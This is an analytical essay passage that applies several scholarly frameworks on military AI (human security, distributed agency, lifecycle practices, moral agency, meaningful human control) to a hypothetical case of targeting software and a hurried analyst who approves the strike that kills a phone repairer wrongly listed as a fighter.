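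Emancipatory scholars want to free people from constraints on how they live, while feminist and postcolonial scholars ask whose humanity and knowledge count. All of them would see the repairer as a person who could have explained the phones if anyone had been able to ask him. They would ask who had the power to make his trade look suspicious, and would want residents' testimony and the software's error rates by sex, age and district. Bruun and Bo, researchers at SIPRI, complain that debates on military AI often mention bias but rarely discuss in depth how it leads to harm. Here it does so through the analyst's quick check, which protects women whom the software has wrongly named but does nothing for wrongly named men. These scholars have less to say about the people whom the 108 real fighters threaten.

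Scholars of distributed agency would say that the score, the queue, the clock and the analyst together produced the approval. They would study how each affected the others, using screen recordings, message logs and, ideally, experiments that change one thing at a time. Kahn and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which they varied the description of the adviser. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. A few words on the analyst's screen about the software's performance might therefore affect how many names she approves. The repairer appears in this account mainly as data.

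Bode and her colleagues, who study practices across a system's lifecycle, would ask how 20 seconds became normal and who could have prevented it. They would use contracts, test reports, training manuals and old rosters to look for agents among officials, engineers and trainers as well as analysts. The analyst met only one part of their three-part definition of agency. She could act, because she could reject any name, but she could not foresee the software's errors or deliberate in time. The AutoPractices Project suggests designing screens that show which data made someone a target, and such a screen would have shown her the phones.

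An army could also miss the problem if its lawyers reviewed the software only before buying it. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* attributes the difficulty more to the speed and scale at which such systems are used than to their design. A program that passed review with 10-minute checks could later run with 20-second ones. A lifecycle study would probably find that change, but it might reveal little about the repairer's street.

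Scholars of moral agency would ask whether the analyst made a judgement about killing this man or merely processed his name. Interviews with analysts and records of their refusals could help answer this. *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) extends the concern about the loss of moral restraint to AI targeting that keeps a person in the loop, so her approval alone would not reassure these scholars. Even the slower check might worry them, because two analysts who each clear a name every ten minutes for ten hours have also made killing routine. Heller would want to know how many people soldiers would have wrongly attacked without the software. Both sides concentrate on those who kill and give little attention to what residents do.

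Advocates of meaningful human control would ask whether the analyst had the time, information and authority to refuse, and whether anyone understood both the software's weaknesses and the conditions in which the army used it. They could answer most of this from test results, approval times and a list of the sources she could open. By this standard, the army fails at 20 seconds a name and might pass at ten minutes, although three innocent people would still be on the list. The main agents in this framework are users and commanders, and residents have no say in how much control is enough.

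| Framework | Main agents | Question about the strike | Evidence needed | Who may be overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Security | Residents, and the agencies that protect them | Who is less safe, and how? | Interviews and household surveys | The analyst and her commander |
| Emancipatory, feminist and postcolonial views | People under attack, and those with power over them | Who could make a repairer look like a fighter? | Residents' testimony; error rates by sex, age and district | People whom the real fighters threaten |
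| Distributed agency | People and machines together | How did the score, the clock and the analyst affect one another? | Screen recordings, logs and experiments | The repairer, except as data |
| Practices and the lifecycle | Officials, engineers, trainers, commanders and analysts | How did 20 seconds become normal? | Contracts, tests, manuals and rosters | Residents |
| Moral agency | Those who kill or order killing | Did anyone judge that this man should die? | Interviews, records of refusals and comparisons with soldiers | Residents, except as targets |
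| Meaningful human control | Users and commanders | Could the analyst have made an informed refusal? | Test results, approval times and access to other sources | Residents, when others set the standard |

### Removing the analyst

If the army removes the analyst and the drone attacks everyone on the list without further approval, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon system, and none of the 12 wrong names is rejected. If each strike kills only the person named, three more innocent people die per shift than with a hurried analyst, and nine more than with careful analysts. The drone also attacks any fighters whose names an analyst would have wrongly rejected.

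The legal position changes most. The US directive on autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks mainly cover weapons that attack without a person's approval, so they would now apply. Removing the hurried analyst leads to three more deaths, but cutting the checks from ten minutes to 20 seconds had already led to six, and neither the directive nor the talks applied to that change. Governments that regulate only the analyst's removal will miss the change that caused more deaths. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* compares how both technologies shape people's roles across the targeting process, which suits this case better than a rule that depends on the last approval.

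An autonomous weapon applies a general decision that people made in advance, whereas support software informs a decision about a particular target. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, uses this distinction to argue that both can undermine the assessment of circumstances that the law requires, and that human approval may only make the strike look legitimate. This describes the 20-second check well, but Villar goes too far in arguing that operators who receive finished target profiles cannot gain the awareness they need. An analyst with ten minutes and the phone records gains that awareness and saves the repairer.

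Among scholars of moral agency, Leveringhaus would see an important change because nobody can now refuse at the last moment. Renic and Schwarz accept that people in such systems constantly fail to use proper judgement, but argue that autonomous weapons "lack the very capacity" for it. The hurried analyst might pause over a name that bothers her, but the weapon won't. Heller's test would count against this weapon if soldiers make fewer unlawful attacks than it does. He would probably accept it if better software wrongly named only two people and soldiers could not match that.

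Removing the analyst also makes it harder to say who decided to kill the repairer. The ethicist Deane Baker, whom Renic and Schwarz discuss, argues that no one cedes the decision to a machine, because the weapon carries out its users' intentions. Renic and Schwarz side with Thompson Chengeta, who replies that people who design a machine to make every critical decision have delegated legal and ethical judgement to it. If Baker is right, a commander must have decided something definite about people like the repairer before the shift began.

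Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders do this through an "advance control directive", similar to the documents in which patients set out what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would first study the weapon's choices in simulations, slowed down so that people could think about each one, and would then authorise what it may do. Simulations of this drone might show that about one name in ten was wrong, and a commander who approved it anyway could not claim not to have known. The comparison with medicine is limited, though, because the commander, unlike a patient, accepts risks on behalf of someone else, the repairer.

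The other frameworks lead to much the same conclusions as before. The strike would sit closer to the machine end of Bode's line between human and machine agency, but engineers, officials and commanders still shaped the list. Their testing matters more now because nobody will catch their errors later. Residents still have no voice in the strikes. Human Security scholars would find more deaths and probably more fear, and those who share Heyns's view of dignity would see a further wrong. Emancipatory scholars might add that the government now needs the cooperation of one fewer person to kill.

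### Combining the frameworks

Distributed agency and the lifecycle approach work well together, and Bode uses both. Researchers can trace what contributed to the repairer's death and then find out who was in charge of each part. They need to do both because, as Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) explains, many of the most serious risks come from interactions between technology, people and institutions, and cut across every stage. The repairer may have died because of two assumptions, neither of which was absurd on its own. The engineers might have thought a 10 per cent error rate acceptable because they expected careful checks, while the officer who wrote the roster thought quick checks acceptable because he expected reliable software.

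Theories of moral agency and meaningful human control can then help identify who must answer for it. Bode connects these approaches, arguing that a shift towards machine agency reduces the moral agency of both those who use force and those affected by it. She also recommends channels for users to challenge a system's results. The analyst could have used one to report that three names in a single shift were wrong. Someone with more time might then have checked the men for the same fault and found the repairer.

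All of this depends on somebody knowing that the dead man repaired phones. The army's records list him as a fighter, but his neighbours know he wasn't one, and Human Security and postcolonial scholars are the most likely to ask them. Their work can provide the facts on which the other approaches depend, as well as an account of the harm.

The strongest version of distributed agency is harder to combine with the other frameworks. If, as Barad holds, agency is never something a person has, it makes little sense to ask whether the analyst had enough of it or whether the officer who set the pace misused his. Researchers who want to assign duties have to make the more modest claim that machines and procedures affect what people can know and do.

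The frameworks would disagree more deeply if the software improved until all 120 names were right. Heller would not object to the choice of targets, though he would still require the attacks to be proportionate. Some advocates of human control might accept lighter supervision. Renic and Schwarz would still object to a process that kills 120 people in a shift with little thought about any of them, and emancipatory scholars would ask what the war was for and who had agreed to it.

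Even with the original list, these scholars could disagree about whether to hire the second analyst. An advocate of human control would probably welcome her, since she would help save six people in every shift. Some emancipatory critics might fear that more careful checks would make the campaign easier to defend at home and so prolong it. If it lasted long enough, more innocent people could die in total, even with fewer deaths per shift.
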